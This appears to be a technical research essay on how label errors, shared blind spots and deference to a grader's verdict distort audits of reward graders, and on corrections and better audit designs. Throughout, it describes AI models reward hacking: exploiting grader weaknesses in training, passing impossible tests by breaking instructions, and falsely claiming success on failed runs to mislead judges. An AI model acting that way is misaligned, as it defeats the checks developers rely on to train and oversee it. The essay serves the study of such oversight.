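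Obradović applied the definition to BinaxNOW, a widely used rapid antigen test for COVID-19. In the manufacturer's comparison with PCR, the test appeared to miss 8.3% of infections in the interim results and 15.4% in the final results. But PCR also misses infections, often because the swab picked up no virus, and an antigen test on a swab from the same place will probably fail for the same reason. Assuming that PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, Obradović calculated from the same data that the antigen test really missed between 20% and 23.9%.

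The upper figure applies if the antigen test missed every infection that PCR missed. PCR finds 90 of every 100 infections, and the antigen test finds 84.6% of those, or about 76. The lower figure applies if every patient with a positive antigen test and a negative PCR result was really infected, which adds about four to the 76. The antigen test therefore found at most about four of the ten infections that PCR missed. It would have found eight or nine if the two tests' errors were independent. If the 90% is right, the errors in this study were correlated, and 15.4% is too low. The 90% comes from other studies, and a different value would shift the range.

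The range is narrow because PCR was assumed to make no false alarms. It can be far wider when the reference makes both kinds of error. Standard corrections don't solve this because they assume independent errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports simulations in which they all performed poorly when errors were not independent. In one of Obradović's examples, half the patients are sick, the reference is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, and the new test agrees with it on 90% of patients. The same observed results would occur if the new test were perfect and every disagreement were the reference's mistake, or if the new test were right only 80% of the time because it shared all of the reference's mistakes and the disagreements were mistakes of its own.

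By the same reasoning, the table in the main example is consistent with any false-positive rate from 0% to 100% unless the auditor knows how the label errors divide between passed and failed outputs. Suppose the auditor sees 296 outputs labelled bad, of which the grader passed 193 and failed 103, and knows that both overall label error rates are exactly 2%. The auditor can work out that 98 of the 296 are real hacks and 198 are false alarms, but not which ones. All 98 could be among the 103 that the grader failed, so it may have passed no hacks, or among the 193 that it passed, so it may have passed every hack.

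## How audit errors come to follow the grader's verdict

An auditor's mistakes follow the grader's verdicts when the auditor overlooks the same faults as the grader, sees the verdict before choosing a label, or re-checks only the labels that the grader contradicts. Each of these lowers the measured false-positive rate, though not always below the true rate.

### Faults that both the grader and the auditor miss

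Language models that judge agents' work tend to err in the same direction. Sun and colleagues had 27 of them judge the 1,019 computer-use runs in OSReward, which already had careful human labels. Every model's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as a success. This mistake accounted for about two thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each model's. Overall, the models wrongly accepted three runs for every one they wrongly rejected. For the strongest models, the ratio was about two to one.

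The mistakes of lenient graders and lenient auditors cluster on the same runs, which makes the auditor less likely to catch the grader's mistakes. Sun and colleagues set aside 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed. These include 198 of the 579 failures in the full set. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrongly accepted about 64 failures, 60 of them on hard runs. GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted about 71, 64 of them on hard runs.

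Suppose Opus 4.8 is the grader and GPT-5.5 is the auditor. Both make more mistakes on hard runs, but their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. GPT-5.5 would then miss 30% of the failures that Opus 4.8 passed (m₁) but only 10% of those Opus 4.8 caught (m₀). If GPT-5.5 made no other mistakes, it would put the false-positive rate of Opus 4.8 at 9% instead of the true 11%. But GPT-5.5 also rejects 8% of successful runs. Opus 4.8 passes most of these, so they are counted as false positives and raise the measured rate to 13%.

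Human auditors probably share some of these blind spots, because the models do worst on the runs that divided the annotators. On the hard runs, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, and the average model was right 52% of the time.

One reason is that the models rely heavily on the agent's own account of its work. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changing the screenshots altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than repeating the same judgement with some randomness. The text is useful, since accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points without it, but an agent that ends a failed run with a confident claim of success can mislead several judges at once.

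#### Nine judges and two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the mistakes of different models overlap. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Kohli marked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical, averaged 0.391 across all pairs.

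A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

For nine judges, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

Even on the 319 questions where all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 29 times (9.1%). Kohli calculates that about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong if the models' mistakes had been independent. Sun and colleagues found that a vote among three top judges beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point, although at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs.

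Choosing an auditor from a different company doesn't make its mistakes independent. The average correlation was 0.389 between models from different families and about 0.44 between those from the same family. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Panels of ten people did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but Kohli simulated those panels by drawing answers from the pooled results, so the estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable.

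None of these questions involved reward hacks, and many were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons with definite right answers, the panel was right 93% of the time, yet its nine judges were still equivalent to only two independent votes.

We can apply Kohli's correlation to the main example, where the grader passes 5% of hacks (f) and the auditor misses 2% of them (m). The share of hacks that both get wrong is

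f × m + 0.391 × √[f(1 − f) × m(1 − m)]

which is 0.1% + 1.2%, or 1.3%. Dividing by f shows that the auditor misses 26% of the hacks that the grader passed. To keep the overall miss rate at 2%, the auditor must miss only 0.7% of the others. If there are no false alarms, the measured false-positive rate is then 3.8% instead of 5%.

If false alarms have the same correlation with the grader's verdict, the auditor wrongly flags 26% of the good outputs that the grader failed and 0.7% of those it passed. The measured rate is then 25%, compared with 65% when the errors are independent. The correlation removes most of the overstatement, but the estimate is still five times the true rate.

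The overlap also depends on the hack. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which researchers gave judges empty answers, such as a single symbol or a stock phrase that usually opens a chain of reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. If Llama were the grader, Qwen as auditor would miss roughly two thirds of the empty answers Llama accepted, and GPT-4o would miss about one in seven. This assumes that the auditor is no more likely to accept the answers Llama accepts than the ones Llama rejects.

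### Training towards a shared weakness

Apart from the deliberately empty answers, none of the outputs discussed so far were trained to please the judges. During reinforcement learning, some tricks will fool only the grader, and a developer who audits the outputs can find and block them. Tricks that also fool the auditor will become more common, so m₁ may rise even if the auditor's accuracy on ordinary outputs stays the same.

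*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment where this happened. The researchers trained models on tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing, using one judge to supply the reward and a separate "gold-standard" judge to evaluate the trained models. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, models exploited judges that didn't reason before answering, whatever the judges' size. When the training judge did reason, the trained model's outputs fooled the gold judge as well. They won 89.6% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark.

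The attacking model, Llama-3.1-8B, is small by current standards, but it found patterns that worked against much stronger judges such as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The training judges may have shared the gold judge's weaknesses because they had learned from it. Their effectiveness depended on having access to the gold judge's reasoning during training.

If an auditor accepts every bad output that the grader accepts, m₁ is 100% and, without false alarms, the measured false-positive rate is zero. The measured rate could therefore fall during training while the true rate rose.

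Models don't learn to exploit every weakness in a grader, though. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The model learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two.

The best-known claim that training can mislead human evaluators comes from a 2024 study, which reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more convincing without making their answers more accurate. In one task, the model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answer. Other researchers later found that the study's code had cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the text it needed to answer. The reward model, which stood in for human judgement during training, received none of the story at all.

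When the critics restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward. But they tested only one of the study's settings and didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators. One of the original researchers replied that real evaluators often have no time to read long documents either. The original result is therefore better evidence about graders that can't check an answer than about ordinary training.

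### Showing the auditor the verdict

An auditor who sees the grader's verdict may adopt it. Kohn and colleagues include this under incorporation bias, in which a medical test's result helps determine the diagnosis used to evaluate the test. In one study, researchers reported how well a blood protein called troponin T predicted major cardiac events, including heart attacks, but they had used a raised level of troponin T to define a heart attack. Incorporation bias makes a test's sensitivity and specificity look better than they are. For a grader, it raises the measured true-positive rate and lowers the measured false-positive rate.

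Suppose the auditor in the main example first labels every output independently, then sees the grader's verdicts and adopts them in some of the 680 cases where the two disagree. The auditor is equally likely to adopt the grader's verdict whether it is right or wrong.

| Share of disagreements in which the auditor gives way | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Half | 22% |
| 86% | 5% |
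| 95% | 1.7% |
| All | 0% |

The estimate is right when the auditor defers to the grader's verdict 86% of the time, but only by coincidence. An auditor who always defers will report a false positive rate of zero for any grader, however bad.

In a study by Rosset and colleagues, two outside annotators labelled each of 106 web-agent runs, then saw the verdict and scores from the team's Universal Verifier and stated whether they agreed. The annotators changed 34 of about 205 judgements (16.6%), 33 of them towards the verifier's verdict. Thirty-one of those 33 changes were from success to failure, and two were from failure to success.

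Every change of an audit label to match the grader's verdict lowers the grader's measured false-positive rate, even if the new label is wrong. That rate is the share of items labelled bad that the grader passed, and each such change either adds an item the grader failed to that group or removes one it passed.

The published rates imply that the annotators relabelled about 13 of their 30 successes as failures, which raised the number of runs labelled as failures from about 76 to 89. The verifier had passed about four of the failures under both sets of labels, so its measured false-positive rate fell only from 5% to 4%. The same relabelling raised its measured true-positive rate from 38% to 65%.

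The 8% false-positive rate discussed earlier, averaged over three runs of the verifier, also uses the labels from after the annotators saw the verifier's verdict. If those 13 runs were counted as successes again, the rate would be about 9%.

Many of the changes were probably real corrections. One annotator described a task in which the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters, so the annotator trusted its choice, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same results. In another case, the annotator had accepted a list of services at a UPS location because they sounded plausible, then went back to the screenshots and found none of them there.

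But the experiment can't show how many annotators simply deferred to the verifier. Annotators might have changed some labels on a second look even without seeing the verdict, and Rosset and colleagues had no comparison group to test this. They also didn't show anyone a deliberately wrong verdict, which would have revealed how often annotators accept a bad argument.

Even the first round of labels was not fully independent of the verifier. The annotators could see the success criteria it had generated for each task, though not its scores. If those criteria left out a requirement, both the verifier and the annotators could miss it.

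### Re-checking only the disputes

Correcting labels can also introduce a bias, even when no one defers to the grader. When the grader and the auditor disagree, at least one is wrong, so those outputs are an obvious place to look for mistakes. Medical researchers call this approach discrepant analysis. They apply a third test only to the patients on whom the first two disagree.

In the main example, with independent label errors, the outputs fall into four groups.

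| Gold label and grader's verdict | Outputs | Truly bad | Re-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled bad, passed | 193 | 5 | Yes |
| Labelled good, failed | 487 | 2 | Yes |
| Labelled bad, failed | 103 | 93 | No |
| Labelled good, passed | 9,217 | 0 | No |

Suppose a perfect judge re-checks all 680 disputes:

1. Of the 193 apparent false positives, 5 are real hacks and keep their "bad" label. The other 188 become good.
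2. Of the 487 outputs labelled good that the grader failed, 2 turn out to be hacks and become bad.
3. The 103 outputs that both called bad keep their labels, although 10 of them are good.

Now 110 outputs are labeled "bad", and the grader passed 5 of them, so the measured false-positive rate falls from 65% to 4.5%, close to the true rate of 5%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from re-checking the 193 apparent false positives. If the judge re-checked only the other 487 disputes, the measured rate would stay at 65%.

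The estimate is now slightly too low because the remaining errors all push it down. A perfect re-check removes every false alarm on a passed output and every miss on a failed one, which are the errors that raise the estimate. It leaves the mistakes that the auditor and the grader share. In the four-rate formula, a₁ and m₀ become zero:

re-checked odds = πf(1 − m₁) ÷ [π(1 − f) + (1 − π)(1 − t)a₀]

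The true odds are f ÷ (1 − f). In the estimated odds, shared misses (m₁) can only lower the numerator, and shared false alarms (a₀) can only raise the denominator. Apart from sampling noise, a perfect re-check of every dispute therefore never leaves the estimate too high.

The remaining bias depends on how many mistakes the auditor shares with the grader. This table shows the results of the same perfect re-check for three auditors, each of whom wrongly flags 2% of good outputs.

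| Auditor's mistakes | Measured rate before | Measured rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the grader's | 65% | 4.5% |
| Correlated with the grader's, as in Kohli's panel | 25% | 1.6% |
| Misses 80% of successful hacks and 5% of others, with random false alarms | 65% | 0.9% |

#### The dispute in medicine

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, explain why medical statisticians criticised this method, known as discrepant analysis. Re-testing the disagreements always makes the new test look better, and it can't reveal a patient whom both tests misread. They mention a debate over whether the method is still the lesser of two evils, and conclude that either the original or the re-checked estimate can be closer to the truth.

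The method works well when errors are independent. In the main example, it reduces an error of 60 percentage points to half a point. Even a second judge with the same 2% error rates as the auditor would bring the measured rate down to 7%, provided its mistakes were unrelated to those of the auditor and the grader.

The case is weaker when hacks are very rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only 10 of the 10,000 outputs are hacks, but the auditor and the grader still wrongly reject about 10 of the same good outputs. A perfect re-check of the disputes would lower the measured rate from 91% to 2.5%, which is half the true value.

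An invented example by Hawkins and colleagues shows how large the remaining bias can be even for a common condition. In it, 3,000 specimens get both a new test and an imperfect reference test, and 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results get a perfect third test. The new test appears to miss 10% of cases when compared with the reference, but the third test shows that it misses 4.4%. Based on their numbers, re-testing only the disagreements would have given a miss rate of 1.4%.

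That estimate would be too low because of the specimens on which the two tests agreed. The third test found the condition in 15% of those negative on both tests and found no sign of it in 5% of those positive on both. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend re-testing at least a sample of the agreements. The audit of disputed MBPP programs included no such sample.

#### Re-checked answers in physics

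*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and compared their results with experts' solutions. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. Its score was lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked their work, they found subtle errors, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

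The re-check covered answers that Chandra and colleagues had first marked wrong. They describe no similar review of the answers that matched. A re-check of this kind can raise Astra's score but can't lower it.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a larger review of 98 physics questions with rejected answers, all from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewers attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the automatic grader and 8 to the model. After they removed the 86 faulty questions, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. This review of rejected answers would have missed any question where the model happened to match a wrong reference answer.

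Such matches are probably rare in TheoPhysEval, because its answers are mostly numbers that are hard to guess. If an expert and a model make different mistakes, they will almost always get different results, and the disagreement will prompt a re-check. To agree on a wrong number, they would normally have to make the same mistake. This could happen if both used a faulty formula from the same published paper, or if the expert had help from an AI model, as some experts did.

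Auditors of reward graders have less protection because a verdict has only two possible values. If the grader and the auditor are both wrong about an output, they always give the same verdict, even if they are wrong for different reasons.

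## Correcting the measured rate and designing a better audit

An auditor who knows how often the labels are wrong can solve the mixture formula for the true false-positive rate, as long as label errors are independent of the grader's verdict. But in the main example, the corrected rate goes from 13% to below zero when the assumed label false-alarm rate changes by 0.2 percentage points. Auditors of rare hacks will usually gain more from collecting better labels than from correcting for the errors in poor ones.

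### The correction formula

The auditor can read three numbers off the audit table, each as a share of all outputs:

- x, the share that the grader passed and the auditor labelled bad
- y, the share that the grader passed
- B, the share that the auditor labelled bad

With nondifferential label error, these are

x = πf(1 − m) + (1 − π)ta

y = πf + (1 − π)t

B = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a

Subtracting a·y from x removes the good outputs and leaves πf(1 − m − a). Subtracting a from B does the same and leaves π(1 − m − a). Dividing one by the other gives

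f = (x − a·y) ÷ (B − a)

The prevalence and the miss rate cancel, so the auditor needs to know only a, which is 2% in the main example. There, the grader passed 9,410 of the 10,000 outputs, and 296 outputs were labelled bad, including 193 that the grader passed. Subtracting 2% of 9,410 from 193 leaves 4.8, and subtracting 2% of 10,000 from 296 leaves 96. Dividing 4.8 by 96 gives a corrected rate of 5%.

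That answer is correct only because a is exactly 2%. The next table applies the formula to the same audit with other values.

| Assumed label false-alarm rate (a) | Corrected false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 1.5% | 36% |
| 1.9% | 13% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 2.1% | −5% |

When *a* is near 2%, each increase of 0.01 percentage points in *a* lowers the corrected estimate by almost 1 percentage point. To estimate *a* with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the auditor would have to label about 20,000 outputs already known to be good, twice as many as the audit contains.

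The audit does limit a to at most 2.05%, if errors are independent and we ignore sampling noise, because only 193 of the 9,410 passed outputs are labeled "bad". Every value of a from zero to that ceiling fits the table, and the corrected false-positive rate falls from 65% to zero across that range. A negative corrected rate means that the assumed a is too high, chance has distorted the counts, or the errors aren't independent.

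Chance alone can make the corrected rate very inaccurate, even if the auditor knows *a* exactly. A count of 193 typically varies by about 14 from one audit to the next, and only about 5 of the 193 are real false positives. With 14 more cases the formula would give 17%, and with 14 fewer, −11%. The 95% interval runs from about −22% to 32%. An auditor would need about 390,000 outputs to match the precision that perfect labels give with 10,000.

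The formula is much less sensitive to errors in a when bad outputs are common. If half the outputs are bad, assuming an a of 1.9% or 2.1% instead of 2% changes the answer only to 5.1% or 4.9%.

Someone also has to measure a. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a related correction for scores from AI judges, and treats human labels as correct when estimating how often a judge errs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds a second correction, for errors in those human labels. It uses the same algebra and independence assumption, and it requires known error rates for the humans, which must come from another set of labels.

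### The formula in medicine

Medical researchers have had this correction for decades. Staquet and colleagues published a version in 1981, and Gart and Buck derived an equivalent one while working on how to estimate how common a disease is from screening tests. Sherwin could not find enough detail in the earlier papers to check their derivations, so he derived the correction himself from diagrams of how a reference test sorts patients. He solved one pair of equations for the true numbers of sick and healthy patients and a second pair for the new test's sensitivity and specificity. He assumed that the two tests err independently, which he considers reasonable if they work by different mechanisms. By that standard, a person reading code is a better check on a test suite than a second test suite.

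One of Sherwin's examples produces an impossible value. In it, 50 of 110 patients test positive on a reference test that misses 25% of sick patients and mislabels 10% of healthy ones. Sherwin reports a corrected specificity of 1.00 for the new test, but his formula gives 1.015, which would mean that the new test correctly clears 101.5% of healthy patients. More than half of these patients are sick, so rarity isn't the cause.

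*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested the Staquet formula on simulated studies of 50 to 1,000 patients. The formula was accurate when errors were independent and 30% of patients were sick. When fewer than 10% or more than 90% were sick, it sometimes gave values below 0% or above 100%. At prevalences of 1% and 2%, its average estimate of sensitivity was several trillion. The formula probably divided by nearly zero in some samples, because the share of patients labelled sick almost equalled the assumed false-alarm rate.

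The same simulations included a second method, attributed to Brenner, which was worse than making no correction. Sherwin suspects that the comparison relied on a misreading of Brenner's equations, and the algebra supports this. The equations calculate the apparent sensitivity from the true one, so entering an apparent value adds the distortion a second time. In the main example, this would change 65% to 77%.

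The Staquet formula can fail when errors are correlated. In one scenario, the new test is right 80% of the time, the reference is right 90% of the time, and they tend to err on the same patients. If 30% of patients are sick, the uncorrected sensitivity is 82%, close to the true 80%, because the correlation nearly cancels the effect of the reference's false alarms. The Staquet formula corrects only for the false alarms, so it gives 101%.

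In one real study from the comparison, the corrected result depends heavily on the assumed error rates. The study tested a cell-sample method for finding precancerous changes in patients with HIV, with biopsy as the reference. The method detected 40 of the 62 patients with a positive biopsy, or 65%. An earlier study estimated that biopsy falsely flags 9% of healthy patients. With that estimate, the correction raises the detection rate to 89%, with a published interval of 79% to 95%. If biopsy falsely flagged 12% instead, the corrected rate would be 106%. The published interval is too narrow because it was calculated as if the 9% were exact.

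When nobody knows how the grader's errors and the label errors overlap, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single corrected rate. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates a model's apparent accuracy under the most and the least possible agreement between the model and the labels. Applied to the main example, this method gives measured false-positive rates from 1% to 69% for the same grader and the same overall label error rates.

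### Labelling the "bad" outputs again

Removing false alarms takes less work than estimating how many there are. Suppose a second auditor relabels all 296 outputs that the first auditor called bad, without seeing the first label or the grader's verdict. A bad label is kept only if the second auditor agrees with it. The second auditor also has error rates of 2%.

1. Of the 98 real hacks in the pile, about 96 stay. The grader had passed 4.8 of them.
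2. Of the 198 good outputs, about 4 stay. The grader had passed 3.8 of them.
3. The measured false-positive rate is therefore 8.6 ÷ 100, or 8.6%.

Relabelling 3% of the outputs reduced the rate from 65% to 8.6%, because a false alarm now requires two mistakes, which lowers a from 2% to 0.04%. Having a third auditor relabel the remaining 100 would reduce the rate to 5.1%. Each round also misses a few real hacks, but these misses don't bias f when they are independent of the verdict.

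Unlike in a re-check of disputes, the second auditor must relabel the outputs that the grader failed as well as those it passed. Mixing in some outputs that the first auditor called good also helps, because a second auditor who knows that every output was labelled bad may defer to that label.

All of this depends on the two auditors making different mistakes. In the HackTrace audit, five of the seven disputed "hack" labels came from one disagreement about whether editing a test file counts as a hack. If five sevenths of the false alarms in the main example were of that kind and the second auditor followed the same rule as the first, relabelling would reduce the measured rate only to 59%. Asking the same AI model twice is risky for a similar reason. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proposes a statistical model for repeated AI judgements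 with correlated errors.

Review can reverse a large share of labels. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used an AI judge to label whether texts revealed a patient's diagnosis. A person who labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the judge's answers found that 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong and that it had missed no positives. An annotator then reviewed every positive label that rested on symptoms alone and reversed 118 of 186 reference labels and 890 of 1,084 labels on model-written text. The team also changed 24 of the 29 negative labels that conflicted with evidence the judge had cited, corrections that a review of positive labels alone would have missed.

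#### Sampling the outputs nobody disputed

Hacks that the auditor labelled good are never relabelled. To find them, Hawkins and colleagues re-test a random sample from each of the four combinations of label and verdict. They multiply each combination's share of the total by the share of its sample that is truly positive, then add the results. Their method doesn't assume independent errors. In their invented example, estimating sensitivity to within 1.4 percentage points took 800 perfect tests, compared with about 1,450 for a simple random sample of specimens.

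That saving depends on the condition being common, as it was in their example. In the main example, 9,217 outputs passed and were labeled "good". If a perfect judge re-reads 200 of them and finds no hacks, the rest could still contain about 138 hacks, and the true false-positive rate could be as high as 60%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five hidden hacks, the judge would have to re-read about 4,150 outputs.

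### Adding more bad outputs

Auditing a sample in which half the outputs are bad lowers the measured rate to about 7%, and relabelling the "bad" ones then lowers it to 5.0%. But hacks are rare in most natural data, so the extra bad outputs are hard to collect from it.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, faced this problem when they built HackBench, a set of long transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research. Their agents rarely hacked when told not to, and the hacks that occurred were of only a few types. So they used 41 transcripts with natural hacks and made another 128 by planting hacks in real transcripts. A model inserted commands for one of eight types of hack and then edited the later terminal output to match. Two other models checked that each insertion was a hack and that the transcript still made sense, and people settled the cases where the two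 disagreed. The label of a planted hack therefore still depended on judgement. An auditor also couldn't use HackBench to measure t, because every transcript in it contains a hack.

Planted hacks may be easier to catch than natural ones. METR's MALT dataset (2025) includes 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking and 1,505 runs in which METR told models to misbehave, for instance by sabotaging the task. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious. Training also favours hacks that get past the grader, and planted hacks haven't gone through that selection, so a false positive rate measured on them will probably be too low late in training.

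The source of the examples can matter more than label errors in a balanced set. Quan and colleagues found that the detection rates of their four best detectors with complete results were 25 to 28 percentage points lower on hacks in MALT and TRACE, which contain long runs with tools, than on hacks in their other sources. The same drop in a grader's detection rate would raise f by 25 to 28 points. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader, used without reference answers, that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. They recommend measuring error rates on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. An auditor who adds planted hacks should report a separate rate for them.

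### Labels that are correct by construction

For some tasks, an auditor can create outputs whose correct label is certain. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) did this for four programs that grade answers to mathematics problems. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Each rewrite is correct, so any rejection must be the grader's mistake.

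The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. For the most widely used library in its default setting, 93% of the failures involved only spaces and punctuation. In audit terms, Xin measured t on these rewrites without any label errors.

#### Wrong answers made to order

The same idea works for false positives if the auditor changes an answer so that it must be wrong. Xin added or subtracted one from whole-number answers. Three graders rejected every altered answer. The fourth treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It therefore rejected all 1,081 altered answers it judged when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted all 206 when the correct answer was larger.

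That proves there is a hole in the grader, but the overall rate of 16% is just the share of test answers that were 10,000 or larger, not an estimate of f in training. A model that never makes off-by-one errors would never benefit from the hole, but one that learned to exploit it could pass every time. Xin makes the same point about the rewrites, which real models don't produce at equal rates.

A rate of zero on constructed outputs can also mislead. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) ran 80 deliberately wrong inputs through a program that checks whether data has the right structure. The program accepted none, but only because it couldn't read any of them. Xin therefore counts crashes separately from rejections.

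Even the label can be debatable. In another of Ray's tests, a popular mathematics grader accepted 10 of 60 answers designed to be wrong. All ten mentioned the right number in a sentence but didn't mark it as the final answer, so they are false positives under Ray's rule. A developer who cares only about the number would call them correct, and the grader's false positive rate on this test would be zero.

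#### Tasks that no honest output can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for programming problems to contradict the instructions, for example by demanding 5 where the correct result is 4. Any program that passes must have broken the instructions, so every pass is a real false positive produced by a model. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects.

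This 76% is a share of all attempts, not of bad outputs, so it isn't f. The failed attempts include both honest programs that followed the instructions and hacks that didn't work, and nobody has separated them. But an auditor can give the passing runs to a different grader. Zhong and colleagues did this with AI monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming puzzles and 42% to 65% on the software projects. The monitors therefore had false-positive rates of 11% to 14% on the puzzles and 35% to 58% on the projects, with almost no risk of error from label false alarms.

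A model wrote the altered tests, and some were faulty. For the software projects, Zhong and colleagues ran the original solution and an empty one against each altered test file, and removed the 8.8% of single-value changes and 3.4% of added contradictions that either solution could pass. This check misses test files that don't run at all, because neither solution can pass them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the same benchmark, dropped 54 of 348 single-value tasks and 66 of 348 contradiction tasks because the altered test file was broken, for example because it would not compile.

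*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a way to prove that such conflicts exist before any agent attempts a task. A model that can't see the tests translates the instructions into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Lean then checks whether any program could satisfy both the instructions and the tests. The system missed 8.1% of conflicts, while an AI judge missed 39.8%. The proof is certain only for the translated instructions, so a mistranslation could still produce a wrong label.

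An audit can also detect false positives without human labels. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) re-scores each answer on a logically equivalent version of the same task. A model that has found the general rule passes both versions, while one that has only listed the expected results fails the second. This method works on natural outputs, but only for tasks where someone can construct an equivalent version.

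#### Tests that never reject a correct output

When hacks are rare, an audit method that misses half of them can be more useful than one that finds nearly all, if it raises no false alarms. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) compares two ways of finding planted faults in mathematical models written by AI. A set of tests that a correct model always passes, so that any failure proves a fault, caught 47.7% of the faults. A vote over five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 93.2% but also flagged 11.7% of the correct models.

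In the main example, those error rates would make the AI vote produce a measured false-positive rate of 88%. The tests would give 5%, based on about 48 hacks, as long as the tests and the grader don't miss the same hacks.

### What an auditor should publish

A single false-positive rate doesn't contain enough information for a reader to correct it. An auditor should also publish:

- the number of outputs with each combination of label and verdict, and how many received no verdict
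- how the auditor chose the outputs, which came from which stage of training, and how many were planted
- the rule for calling an output bad, and how many labels depended on a disputed reading of it
- the label error rates a and m, with the counts behind them, separately for outputs that the grader passed and failed if possible
- who saw the grader's verdict, which labels someone checked again, and the counts before and after any changes
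- the exact version and settings of the grader

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that authors should say whether they have corrected a figure and which sources of random variation its confidence interval covers.

Suppose the auditor in the main example publishes the four counts, 193, 103, 9,217 and 487, and adds that in a separate check the labels were wrong on 20 of 1,000 outputs known to be good. The 95% interval for a is then 1.3% to 3.1%. At 1.3% the correction formula gives a false-positive rate of 43%, and above 2.05% it gives zero or less. Readers can then work out that the measured 65% is almost certainly too high, and that the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 43% even if errors are independent and the main audit has no sampling noise.

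## What a distorted rate does to grader choice and to training

Developers measure a grader's false-positive rate to compare it with other graders, or to decide how far to trust its rewards. Label errors can make the worse of two graders look better, and a good grader look too weak to train with. An audit that overlooks successful hacks can make a weak grader look good enough to train with, which is more dangerous because the model may learn to repeat a hack that nobody has noticed.

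### When the worse grader looks better

Suppose a developer uses the same labels to audit two graders on the 10,000 outputs from the main example. Grader A is the usual one, with f at 5% and t at 95%. Grader B is worse in both respects, passing 20% of hacks and only 70% of good outputs.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| True false-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Passes among the 98 hacks labelled bad | 5 | 20 |
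| Passes among the 198 good outputs labelled bad | 188 | 139 |
| Measured false-positive rate | 65% | 53% |

Grader B passes four times as many hacks as grader A, but its measured false-positive rate is 12 percentage points lower. It wrongly fails 59 of the good outputs mislabelled as hacks, compared with 10 for grader A, and the audit counts each of these mistakes as a hack caught.

With w as the truly bad share of the outputs labelled bad, the mixture formula gives the difference between the two measured rates:

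measured f(B) − measured f(A) = w × [f(B) − f(A)] − (1 − w) × [t(A) − t(B)]

The ranking reverses when the second term is larger than the first, which means

[t(A) − t(B)] ÷ [f(B) − f(A)] > w ÷ (1 − w)

The right-hand side is the number of real hacks for each mislabelled good output in the "bad" pile, which here is 98 ÷ 198, or about 0.5. Grader A is 25 points better on t and 15 points better on f. That ratio is 1.7, which exceeds 0.5, so the ranking reverses. Grader B would look worse than A only if it passed more than about 88% of good outputs. If half the outputs were bad, the right-hand side would be 49 and a reversal would be very unlikely.

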